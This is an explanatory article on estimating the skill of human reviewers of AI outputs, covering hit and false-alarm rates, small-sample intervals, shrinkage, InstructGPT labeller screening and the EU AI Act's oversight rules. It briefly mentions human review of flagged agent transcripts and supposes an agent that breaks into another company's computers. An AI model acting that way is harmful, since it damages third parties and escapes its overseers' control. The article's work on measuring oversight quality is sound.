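# Estimating the skill of human reviewers of AI outputs from few examples

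## What reviewer skill means and how it is judged today

In human review of AI outputs, people judge whether an AI system's answer, code or course of action is sound, or which of two answers is better. Developers depend on these judgments to train and measure their systems, and companies and public bodies depend on them to catch errors in use. The people who make the judgments are reviewers, and whoever decides how far to rely on a judgment is the overseer. The overseer is usually an organisation, but is sometimes one manager or a program that routes cases among reviewers.

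Some reviewers make many more mistakes than others, so an overseer needs to estimate each reviewer's skill. The obvious way is to compare the reviewer's verdicts with the correct ones, but correct verdicts are scarce, because reviewers are needed for cases where the overseer doesn't already have them. In practice, the overseer relies on a handful of known-answer items, which are cases whose correct verdict the overseer already has, or on a proxy such as a degree or the reviewer's own claim to be skilled.

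### Who reviews what

Some reviewers compare outputs so that a developer can train on their preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each request by quality, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request. OpenAI trained a separate model, the reward model, to predict which response in a pair a contractor would prefer, and then trained the main model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A contractor's mistakes therefore slightly affect what the system learns.

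Other reviewers grade outputs for evaluations, the tests a developer or an outside body uses to measure a model. The InstructGPT contractors, who also labelled training data, rated single outputs from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each one invented facts, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. Errors at this stage distort what people believe about the model without changing the model itself. OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reviewer may apply one of these standards well and the other badly, so skill is always specific to a task and its instructions.

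A newer job is reviewing flagged agent transcripts. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs or searching the web, and the transcript is the log of those steps. A monitoring program flags transcripts that look suspicious, and a person reads them and decides whether the agent did something it should not have done. The transcripts can be long, real problems may be rare among them, and published tests of these reviewers are hard to find.

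A reviewer who picks at random between two responses, one of which is better, is right half the time. Graders and transcript readers mostly judge instead whether an output is sound or flawed, and the meaning of their scores depends on the mix of sound and flawed cases.

### Accuracy, hit rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose 1,000 outputs await review and 50 of them are flawed. The base rate, which is the share of outputs that are flawed, is 5%. One reviewer reads every output and makes some mistakes, while another approves everything without reading it.

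| | Reads every output | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected (of 50) | 40 | 0 |
| Flawed outputs approved (of 50) | 10 | 50 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 950) | 95 | 0 |
| Sound outputs approved (of 950) | 855 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 95% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects. The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer accepts, which is 20% for the reviewer who reads. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects.

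The reviewer who approves everything is 95% accurate and catches nothing. The one who does the work scores lower. The reason is visible once accuracy is written in terms of the other quantities. With base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

accuracy = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F).

At a base rate of 5%, the first term can add at most five percentage points, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how rarely the reviewer rejects sound work. If half the outputs are flawed, the order reverses, and the reader scores 85% while the approver scores 50%. With these rates, approving everything gives the higher accuracy whenever fewer than one output in nine is flawed. An accuracy figure reported without a base rate is therefore nearly useless for deciding whom to trust with rare flaws.

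The base rate also affects how likely a rejected output is to be flawed. The reader in the table rejects 135 outputs, of which only 40 are really flawed, so about seven in ten rejections are false alarms even though the false-alarm rate is only 10%. The hit rate is also insufficient on its own, since a person who rejects everything has a perfect one, so the two rates have to be reported together.

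### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers can differ in both rates for two reasons. One may see flaws that the other misses, or both may see the same things but one rejects on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two causes.

The theory starts from an assumption about what happens in the reviewer's head. Each output leaves an impression of how wrong it looks, which one can picture as a point on a line. Flawed outputs tend to land further along the line than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, each spread out in a bell curve of the same width. The reviewer has a threshold and rejects whatever lands beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them; a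 negative value means a reviewer who rejects readily. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The reader in the table has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22, which indicates a slight reluctance to reject. A colleague with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would have a c of −0.22 but the same d′, so the two are equally good at telling flawed work from sound. On the 1,000 outputs, the colleague would catch 45 flaws instead of 40 but wrongly reject 190 sound outputs instead of 95. The colleague's accuracy would be 80.5%, compared with the reader's 89.5%, and an overseer who ranked them by accuracy would think the colleague clearly worse.

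This has happened with language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's list of requirements. Half the recommendations met every requirement and half broke exactly one, and the evidence of the breach was always included. Some recommendations came with no account of how they had been checked, while others came with accounts of varying length, up to a long walkthrough claiming that every point had been verified. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it concerned, accuracy across the five models fell from 80% to 70% as the accounts grew longer. The hit rate stayed at 99% or above, but the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. The criterion (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.58, while sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy fell because the models started rejecting more recommendations of both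 kinds, and since they already caught nearly every flaw, the extra rejections fell on sound ones. Judged on accuracy alone, the models would seem to have become worse at the job.

The d′ values deserve some caution because, when reviewers catch almost every flaw, the estimate depends on a few misses and on the correction for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, where z is not finite. The rise in false alarms needs no such correction and is the firmer finding. Chen and colleagues also did not test human reviewers on these items. They cite older research on people monitoring automated equipment, in which decision aids changed people's readiness to reject but not their sensitivity. It is not known whether people would react to these accounts as the models did.

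The distinction matters because low sensitivity calls for training or a different reviewer, while a badly placed criterion may need only a new instruction about when to reject. The right criterion depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the reviewer may not know. In the restaurant test, moving from no account to a detailed one would prevent 7 missed flaws and add 105 false alarms per 1,000 items split evenly. This is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does more than fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed flaw is plainly not that harmful in restaurant tips, but it might be in the log of an agent that may have broken into another company's computers.

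### How overseers judge competence in practice

Few of the usual ways of judging a reviewer produce a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Separating the sources of a reviewer's mistakes helps show what they produce instead. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow from psychology and survey research the idea that a human label is a measurement with error, and divide that error into parts due to the item, the person and the moment. An ambiguous claim leads even careful people to make mistakes. A reviewer without medical knowledge will repeatedly get a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures wrong. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is may still mark that claim false when tired. Competence, as the word is normally used, is the lasting part that belongs to the person, but any actual verdict contains all three.

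Credentials are evidence only of the lasting part of a reviewer's skill. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who oversee a running AI system are typically domain experts, chosen because they have the background to judge whether an output is right, or people specially trained to spot AI failures. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (including being sober and not exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. A diploma is evidence of the required knowledge but hardly of the other three conditions.

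Expertise in a subject is also not enough to know how to review work in it. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every grade anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to help design better interfaces and did not measure skill, but they show experts working under conditions in which their qualifications would be a poor predictor of the share of errors they catch.

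Self-reported confidence is even easier to collect, but its usefulness varies from one reviewer to the next. The models in the restaurant test gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each verdict. One of them, qwen3-next-80b, averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, a difference too small to act on. Another, gemma-3-27b, averaged 75.6 and 91.3 in the same two situations, so a low rating from that model did suggest a possible error. It took a comparison with known answers to find out which model's ratings were informative, and an overseer who wants to use a person's confidence has to make the same comparison.

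Spot checks come closer to measurement. The overseer, or a trusted senior colleague, rechecks a sample of a reviewer's finished work and counts the mistakes. The base rate is again the problem. Suppose the overseer rechecks 20 randomly chosen approvals from each of the two reviewers in the table. The reviewer who approves everything has let through 50 flaws in 1,000 approvals, yet more than a third of such samples would contain none of them. For the reviewer who reads, with 10 flaws in 865 approvals, about four in five samples would contain none. The overseer should therefore often expect a clean spot check from either reviewer. Checking rejections as well helps, because a reviewer who never rejects anything will at least stand out.

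The remaining methods are to give candidates an entry test on prepared cases before hiring them, and to measure how well reviewers agree with the developer's own staff. The staff usually supply the marking scheme for the entry test.

### OpenAI's screening of labellers for InstructGPT

The 2022 InstructGPT project combined most of these methods, and its paper gives enough detail to examine how reviewers were selected. The paper is not a guide to what OpenAI or anyone else does now.

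OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues chose them from a larger pool using three tests and a self-assessment. In the first test, candidates flagged sensitive material, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, in prompts and responses that the researchers had also labelled. In the second, they ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings. In the third, they wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the responses from 1 to 7. For the self-assessment, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cut-offs at 75% agreement for the first two tests and 6 out of 7 for the third. Because of the self-assessment,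 they made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised data.

So the answer key, the verdicts counted as correct when scoring reviewers, was the opinion of OpenAI's researchers. There may be no better key for rankings of overall quality, but the test measured only how closely reviewers agreed with the researchers, which leaves open how good the researchers' own verdicts were. Some evidence comes from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, where researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Summaries are a narrower task, so the comparison is loose, but if researchers agreed at a similar rate on the InstructGPT prompts, one of them could easily have fallen short of the 75% line when scored against a colleague's verdicts.

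The 75% figure for flagging has a different weakness, the one shown in the table of 1,000 outputs. The description of the screening gives only overall agreement, without separate figures for hits and false alarms or the share of items that were sensitive. If a quarter of the items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75%. The other criteria would probably have exposed such a candidate, but a test meant to find people who notice harmful content should have used the hit rate.

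OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened contractors. These figures do not support the idea that the test selected more reliable judges. They do not show that it selected worse ones either, because reviewers who share a misconception also agree, and inferring skill from agreement requires assumptions beyond these raw percentages. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group, so the screening seems to have mattered little for the project's main result. These comparisons do not show whether it mattered for spotting harmful content, which was its purpose.

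### What the EU AI Act requires

OpenAI could choose its labellers however it liked, but the law now sets requirements for some other reviewers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include remote biometric identification and AI in certain products already under EU safety law. The requirement applies to people who oversee such a system while it is in use, not to contractors who compare outputs for training.

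According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. In signal detection terms, a reviewer who gives in to that tendency has either moved the criterion towards approval or stopped looking closely enough to have much sensitivity. Being aware of the bias does not establish a reviewer's hit rate, and the article does not set a level for it.

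Article 26(2) requires deployers (the organisations that use the system) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An amendment of July 2026 did not change this wording, as shown in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the law as consolidated that month. Article 14 also requires competence in one special case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

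Neither article contains a test, a minimum score or a method for measuring competence. A deployer could cite a diploma, a training course or a trial on items with known answers, and the articles don't rank these. Leaving the choice of test open may be reasonable, because a test that suits someone checking a biometric match would not suit someone checking a medical device. But it also means a deployer can formally comply with reviewers whose hit rate nobody has estimated.

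None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The legislators cited delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened the duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The Commission remains responsible for guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, which could still include a way of measuring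 competence.

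## What a short test can show about one reviewer

Tests that use items with known answers are usually short because correct verdicts are scarce. Suppose a reviewer judges ten outputs and gets nine right. The obvious estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is 90%, but someone whose true accuracy is 70% would get nine or ten right about 15% of the time, so the overseer can't rule out 70%.

### Intervals for small scores

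Statisticians express the uncertainty in a score with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges contain the true value. For nine right out of ten, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. A reviewer whose true accuracy was at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring nine or more, and one at the upper end would have the same chance of scoring nine or fewer. For 90 right out of 100, the interval is about 82% to 95%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many items.

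Introductory courses usually teach a simpler formula. For a score p on n items, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For nine out of ten, this formula gives a range of 71% to 109%, whose upper limit is impossible and whose lower limit is too high. For ten out of ten it gives 100% to 100%, as though ten correct verdicts proved that the reviewer never errs. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the formula also fails in tests that look large enough. If a person's true error rate is 0.5%, the 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% with 592.

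The textbook formula is also still used for small tests of AI systems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports 80,000 simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with known true accuracies, and counts how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The paper is about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a person whose every verdict is either right or wrong.

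| Method | 9 right out of 10 | 10 right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 71% to 109% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 56% to 99.7% | 69% to 100% |
| Wilson | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 59% to 98% | 72% to 99.8% |

The Wilson interval uses a corrected version of the textbook formula. The Bayesian interval treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test and then updates on the score. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. For tests of up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different starting point. They consider the exact interval wasteful because it is wider than necessary and usually contains the true accuracy more than 95% of the time. An overseer who needs the interval to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time might still prefer it. The choice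 matters little here, since every defensible method gives a range of nearly 40 percentage points or more for a score of nine out of ten.

These calculations assume that the items are a random sample of the work and that the verdicts are independent. Ten questions about the same agent transcript break the second assumption, because a reviewer who misunderstands the transcript may get several of them wrong together. Suppose a test has 20 items, five from each of four transcripts, and verdicts on the same transcript have a correlation of 0.3. The 20 verdicts contain about as much information as nine independent ones. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals for small tests were too narrow even with the usual correction for such groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every test size.

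### Comparing two reviewers

To tell a reviewer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time, an overseer needs to test each on about 200 items. With that many, the overseer has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally good reviewers. With ten items each, the weaker reviewer scores higher about one time in six, and the two tie about one time in five.

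Giving both reviewers the same items can reduce the number needed to compare them. Some items are hard for everyone, and that difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out. In the most favourable case, where the better reviewer errs only on items the other also gets wrong, about 80 shared items would be enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, a shared test needs almost as many items as separate tests.

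An overseer who has to choose between two reviewers today may only need to know which is probably better. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods give the probability that one test-taker is better than another. Starting from uniform priors, a reviewer who scores nine out of ten has about a 71% chance of being more accurate than one who scores eight out of ten. The overseer could reasonably give the first reviewer the next urgent case on that basis, though it would be weak grounds for dismissing the second.

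Pass marks turn these uncertain scores into firm decisions. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes how online labelling platforms screened workers at the time. Workers first took a quiz made up only of known-answer items, and only those who reached a set accuracy could start. The platforms then hid more of these items among the real tasks and removed workers who did badly on them. They typically discarded all of a removed worker's answers and had others redo the work.

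Suppose the quiz has ten items and the pass mark is eight. About a third of reviewers who are 80% accurate will fail, while about one in twenty people who guess on yes-or-no items will pass. Raising the mark to nine lets only about one guesser in a hundred pass, but it also fails more than 60% of reviewers who are 80% accurate. If the platform then removes anyone who scores below seven on a batch of ten hidden items, a reviewer who stays 80% accurate has about a 47% chance of removal within five batches.

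### Why the hit rate is harder to learn

The examples so far concern accuracy, which uses every item in the test. The hit rate uses only the flawed ones. If a reviewer rejects all of ten flawed outputs, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 26%, because a reviewer who misses 26% of flaws would still catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. (This bound is one-sided, since the overseer only needs to know how bad the miss rate could be.)

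Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule of three, which applies to more than 30 patients. After n cases without a complication, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. A reviewer would therefore have to catch 60 flaws out of 60 before the overseer could put the miss rate below about 5%.

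A random sample of real work rarely contains 60 flaws. At a base rate of 2%, 200 random outputs contain about four flawed ones. If the reviewer catches all four, the miss rate could still be as high as 53%. If the reviewer catches three, the exact 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 19% to 99%. The other 196 or so outputs are sound, so the false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 20 of them has a false-alarm rate between about 7% and 15%. Getting 60 flawed outputs at this base rate would take about 3,000 random ones, so test makers usually have to find or make extra flawed items.

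Sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it has the weaknesses of both. If a reviewer catches eight of ten flawed outputs and raises one false alarm on ten sound ones, the estimated d′ is 2.12. It would be 2.56 with one more catch and 1.81 with one fewer. For measures that are not simple averages, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing many plausible sets of underlying rates from a Bayesian model and calculating the measure for each. They tested this on the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of rejections that are justified, and the resulting intervals contained the true value close to as often as they should.

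### Shrinkage towards the group

An overseer usually knows something about a reviewer before the test. If earlier reviewers were right about 80% of the time, a newcomer who gets five out of ten probably has a true accuracy above 50%, and one who gets ten out of ten probably has a true accuracy below 100%. Shrinkage uses this knowledge by moving each reviewer's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data.

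The usual method is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that true accuracies vary across the pool of reviewers along a curve called a beta distribution, and that each person's verdicts are then right or wrong at random at that person's own rate. The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which act like imaginary correct and incorrect verdicts that every reviewer starts with. This starting curve is the prior. After x correct verdicts on n items, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and the estimated accuracy is

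(a + x) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(8, 2) prior has an average of 80% and places most reviewers between 52% and 97%. With this prior, a reviewer who gets nine out of ten has 17 correct verdicts out of 20, counting the prior's ten imaginary verdicts, so the estimate is 85%. Five out of ten becomes 13 out of 20, or 65%. For 90 out of 100 the estimate is 89%, because ten imaginary verdicts have little effect when added to a hundred real ones. The model also gives a range of 67% to 97% for nine out of ten, which is narrower than any of the defensible intervals in the table because the prior has added information.

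Past scores can supply the prior, as long as the overseer separates real differences between people from luck. Suppose many earlier reviewers took the same kind of ten-item test, and their scores averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 17 points. If everyone had been exactly 80% accurate, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 13 points. The extra spread must come from real differences in skill, and the prior that fits both the average and the spread is Beta(8, 2). Half the variance in scores then comes from differences in skill and half from luck, so shrinkage moves a ten-item score halfway to the average. Across the whole pool, this reduces the typical error of an estimate from about 12 points to about 8.5.

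Despite this improvement, some reviewers get less accurate estimates. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no items will score five out of ten on average and receive an estimate of 65%. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time will receive about 89% on average. More testing corrects both estimates, but after only one short test, a reviewer's estimate still depends heavily on how the group performs.

The error is larger when the prior has the wrong shape. Suppose a pool has three careful reviewers, each 90% accurate, for every one who guesses and is right half the time. The average is again 80%, but no reviewer is close to it. A score of five out of ten then almost certainly comes from a guesser, and the best estimate of that reviewer's accuracy is 51%, whereas a Beta(8, 2) prior gives 65%. Fitting a single smooth curve to both groups makes it harder to identify the guessers, who are the reviewers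 an overseer most needs to find.

A reviewer may also come from outside the group that supplied the prior. If the past scores come from general contractors and the newcomer is a specialist physician checking medical answers, shrinkage pulls the physician's estimate towards the average for people with different training. With a prior taken from other specialists, say Beta(19, 1), a score of nine out of ten would give an estimate of 93% instead of 85%. But with separate priors, two people with identical answers get different estimates because of their job titles, and the overseer needs enough past data on each group to justify that.

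Statisticians disagree about how far to trust informative priors. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout, so that the error bars depend only on the test results. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but warn that the knowledge it requires is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for informative priors when an event has not yet been observed, such as a miss by a reviewer who has caught ten flaws out of ten. Priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates in that situation. A uniform prior puts this reviewer's miss rate at 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, puts it at 4.5%. The paper also argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations.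 An overseer who plans as if the miss rate were 26% might pay for a second reader on every case when the likely rate doesn't warrant one.

An overseer with records of many similar reviewers has a strong case for using an informative prior, because those records supply the knowledge that Bowyer and colleagues say is usually missing. The case is weak for the first few reviewers on a new task, where it is more honest to report a wide interval.

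### Picking the top scorers

Choosing reviewers by their scores adds another error. Suppose 20 reviewers are all exactly 80% accurate and each takes a ten-item test. Each has about an 11% chance of a perfect score, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them gets one. An overseer who hires the top scorer will believe that this person is exceptional, but their accuracy on the job will still be 80%.

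Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme scores usually reflect luck as well as skill, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. Real differences in skill weaken the effect but don't remove it. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, people with a perfect score have a true accuracy of 90% on average, so hiring them is sensible, but the overseer should still expect their scores to drop by ten points on average. A fresh test of the shortlisted people gives scores that are not inflated by luck on the first test.

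The effect also applies to low scorers, and it can make training look useful. Reviewers from that pool who score five out of ten will average about 65% on a second test even if nothing happens in between. An overseer who sends them on a course between the tests could easily credit the course with the 15-point gain. Comparing them with reviewers who had the same first score but did not take the course would show whether it helped.

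### Li and Liu's penalty for noisy estimates

Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, studied how to choose a group of workers from their test scores when several workers label each item and a weighted vote decides the answer. Their method gives each worker a value and then decides how many of the top-ranked workers to use. For yes-or-no questions, a worker with score p on n test questions has the value

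(2p − 1)² − 4 × p × (1 − p) / (n − 1)

The first term measures how far the worker is from guessing. It is 0 for a score of one half and 1 for a perfect score. It is also 1 for a worker who gets everything wrong, since reversing their answers would make them all correct. Luck inflates this term, because squaring makes chance departures from one half in either direction look like skill. On ten questions, the first term averages 0.10 for a pure guesser, whose true value is 0. The second term estimates this inflation, and subtracting it makes the value correct on average.

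The method then adds up the values of the top k workers, divides by √k, and uses the k that gives the highest result. For example, four workers who score 9, 9, 8 and 7 out of ten have values of 0.60, 0.60, 0.29 and 0.07. The result is 0.60 for the best worker alone, 0.85 for the best two, 0.86 for the best three and 0.78 for all four. The method therefore uses the best three, because the fourth worker's answers would add more noise than information.

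To test the method, Li and Liu simulated 31 workers labelling 1,000 yes-or-no items after a ten-question test. The workers' true accuracies came from a Beta(2.3, 2) distribution, which averages 53%, so many were no better than guessers. The budget allowed from 3 to 31 workers per item, and the results are averages over 100 runs. The method always chose fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of the larger group the budget allowed. A version without the second term chose slightly more workers and did slightly worse, but the gap between the two versions narrowed as the test grew longer. On three real datasets, each with answers from 31 to 39 workers, small selected groups again did better than large ones.

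The penalty itself, the second term in the formula, gave only a small advantage. When everyone answers the same number of yes-or-no questions, it never changes the ranking of the workers, only the point at which the method stops adding them. It matters more when some people have taken longer tests. A worker with 18 out of 20 has a value of 0.62, compared with 0.60 for one with 9 out of 10, so the method ranks the first worker higher because the same percentage is based on more answers.

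The penalty also falls to zero at a perfect score, where an overseer most needs it, so someone with ten out of ten gets the full value of 1, with no allowance for luck. The textbook interval fails there too, because both estimate the noise from p × (1 − p), which is zero when p is 1. Shrinking the scores first would be one way to fix this. Li and Liu had a related problem with voting weights based on the logarithm of the odds. These weights grow without limit as a score approaches 100%, and they made some results unstable after only ten test questions.

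### People's trust in small samples

Formulas help only if an overseer thinks to use them, and even people with statistical training tend to trust small samples too much. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, a reprint of their 1971 paper), Tversky and Kahneman report asking psychologists at two professional meetings to suppose that a researcher had tested 20 people and found a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The psychologists were asked how likely the result was to be significant, by a one-tailed test, in a new group of ten people analyzed alone.

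The median answer was 85%. If the real effect is as large as the first result suggests, the probability is about 47%. It is probably lower, because researchers tend to follow up results that came out well, and such results regress to the mean just as top scores do. The respondents assumed that a sample of 20 closely matched the whole population and expected a sample of ten to look the same. An overseer who sees a reviewer get nine out of ten right and records "90% accurate" makes a similar mistake.

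This survey is well known, but its evidence is limited. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, called the original article "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and knew of no replication. He wrote this while recommending a plan to repeat the study with members of the public, using several sample sizes instead of one. The original respondents were two small groups of psychologists answering questions about experiments, so the survey can't show how badly a manager would misread a reviewer's test score.

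Practice may reduce the bias. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker gave 100 people with a background in science or social science a training task in which they looked at samples of different sizes and judged whether two samples came from the same population. Their judgments improved with training, and 38% reported learning to wait for larger samples before answering. Such practice may not carry over to other problems, such as interpreting a reviewer's score, unless someone also explains the principle.

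## How many known-answer items to use, and which

Each known-answer item takes the place of a real output that the reviewer could have checked, and someone has to establish its correct verdict first. The overseer needs enough of these items to judge the reviewers' skill, but not so many that the reviewers get little real work done.

### The square-root rule

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out the best balance for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as a price, a probability or the winning margin in a football game. The nearest equivalent in AI review is giving outputs a mark out of 100. In the simplest version of their model,

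answer = true value + the reviewer's bias + noise

A reviewer's bias is the same on every item. One reviewer might mark everything five points too high. The noise varies from item to item and follows a normal distribution with variance σ², which is the same for all reviewers.

The overseer removes the bias in two stages. First, the overseer averages a reviewer's errors on k known-answer items, which gives an estimate of that reviewer's bias. Then the overseer subtracts this estimate from the reviewer's answers on the real items and averages the corrected answers of the r reviewers who saw each item. The expected squared error of that average is

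(σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

The 1 inside the brackets comes from noise in the answers to the real item. The 1/k comes from noise in the test, which leaves each bias estimate slightly wrong. Averaging over r reviewers reduces both.

If k of the ℓ items each reviewer answers have known answers, only ℓ − k are real work, so each real item gets fewer reviewers as k grows. The error is lowest when k is close to √ℓ. For ℓ = 100, this rule of thumb gives 10 known-answer items and the exact formula gives 9. Putting other values of k into the formula shows how much they would increase the error.

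| Known-answer items | Real items | Squared error compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 65% higher |
| 3 | 97 | 13% higher |
| 5 | 95 | 3% higher |
| 9 | 91 | lowest |
| 20 | 80 | 7% higher |
| 50 | 50 | 67% higher |

The best number of known-answer items is 9, but anything from 5 to 20 is nearly as good, so an overseer doesn't need to get the number exactly right. With none, the overseer can't estimate reviewers' biases, and the error has no upper limit. With 9, a reviewer's 100 answers are worth about 82 answers from someone whose bias the overseer already knew. Half of that loss is the 9 answers used on known-answer items, and the other half comes from knowing the bias only roughly.

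The best number of known-answer items is higher if reviewers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their bias. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show that it is then about √(3ℓ), and their fuller formula gives 15 items out of 100. This result is approximate and applies only when there are many known-answer items and many reviewers per real item.

The share of time spent on testing falls as the amount of work grows. In the simple model, a reviewer who will answer 10,000 items needs about 99 known-answer items, or about one in a hundred, as long as the reviewer's bias stays the same. The model includes only the reviewers' time, so the best number will be lower where a specialist needs an hour to establish each correct answer.

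### Using the real items as well

The two-stage method does not use the answers on real items to assess the reviewers who gave them. Yet if one reviewer consistently gives higher marks than everyone else for the same outputs, that reviewer is probably lenient. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also analysed a joint method, which uses every answer to estimate all the biases and true values together, with the known answers held fixed.

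The joint method needs fewer known-answer items, about ℓ/√n, where n is the number of real items. For ℓ = 100, that is 5 known-answer items when there are 400 real ones and 1 when there are 10,000. A few are still needed because comparing reviewers with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. The derivation also assumes that there are as many reviewers as real items and that the overseer assigns the items at random, which would be unusual in a team that reviews AI outputs.

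This saving depends on having the right model. In one simulation, reviewers differed in both bias and noise level, but the analysis assumed that nobody was biased. The best number of known-answer items for the joint method rose to almost half of ℓ, and its error was still clearly larger than the two-stage method's. The best number for the two-stage method stayed close to the prediction. The joint method learns from the real items only through the model, so if the model is wrong, using those items can increase the error. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler recommend using the two-stage method or looking for a better model when there are signs of such a mismatch.

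They also tried both methods on real answers. In one dataset, 155 students at the University of California, Irvine, guessed the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the point differences in 245 American football games, with bookmakers' point spreads used as the correct answers. The predicted number of known-answer items was close to the best number for football. For prices, the best number was higher than predicted, but using the predicted number added little error.

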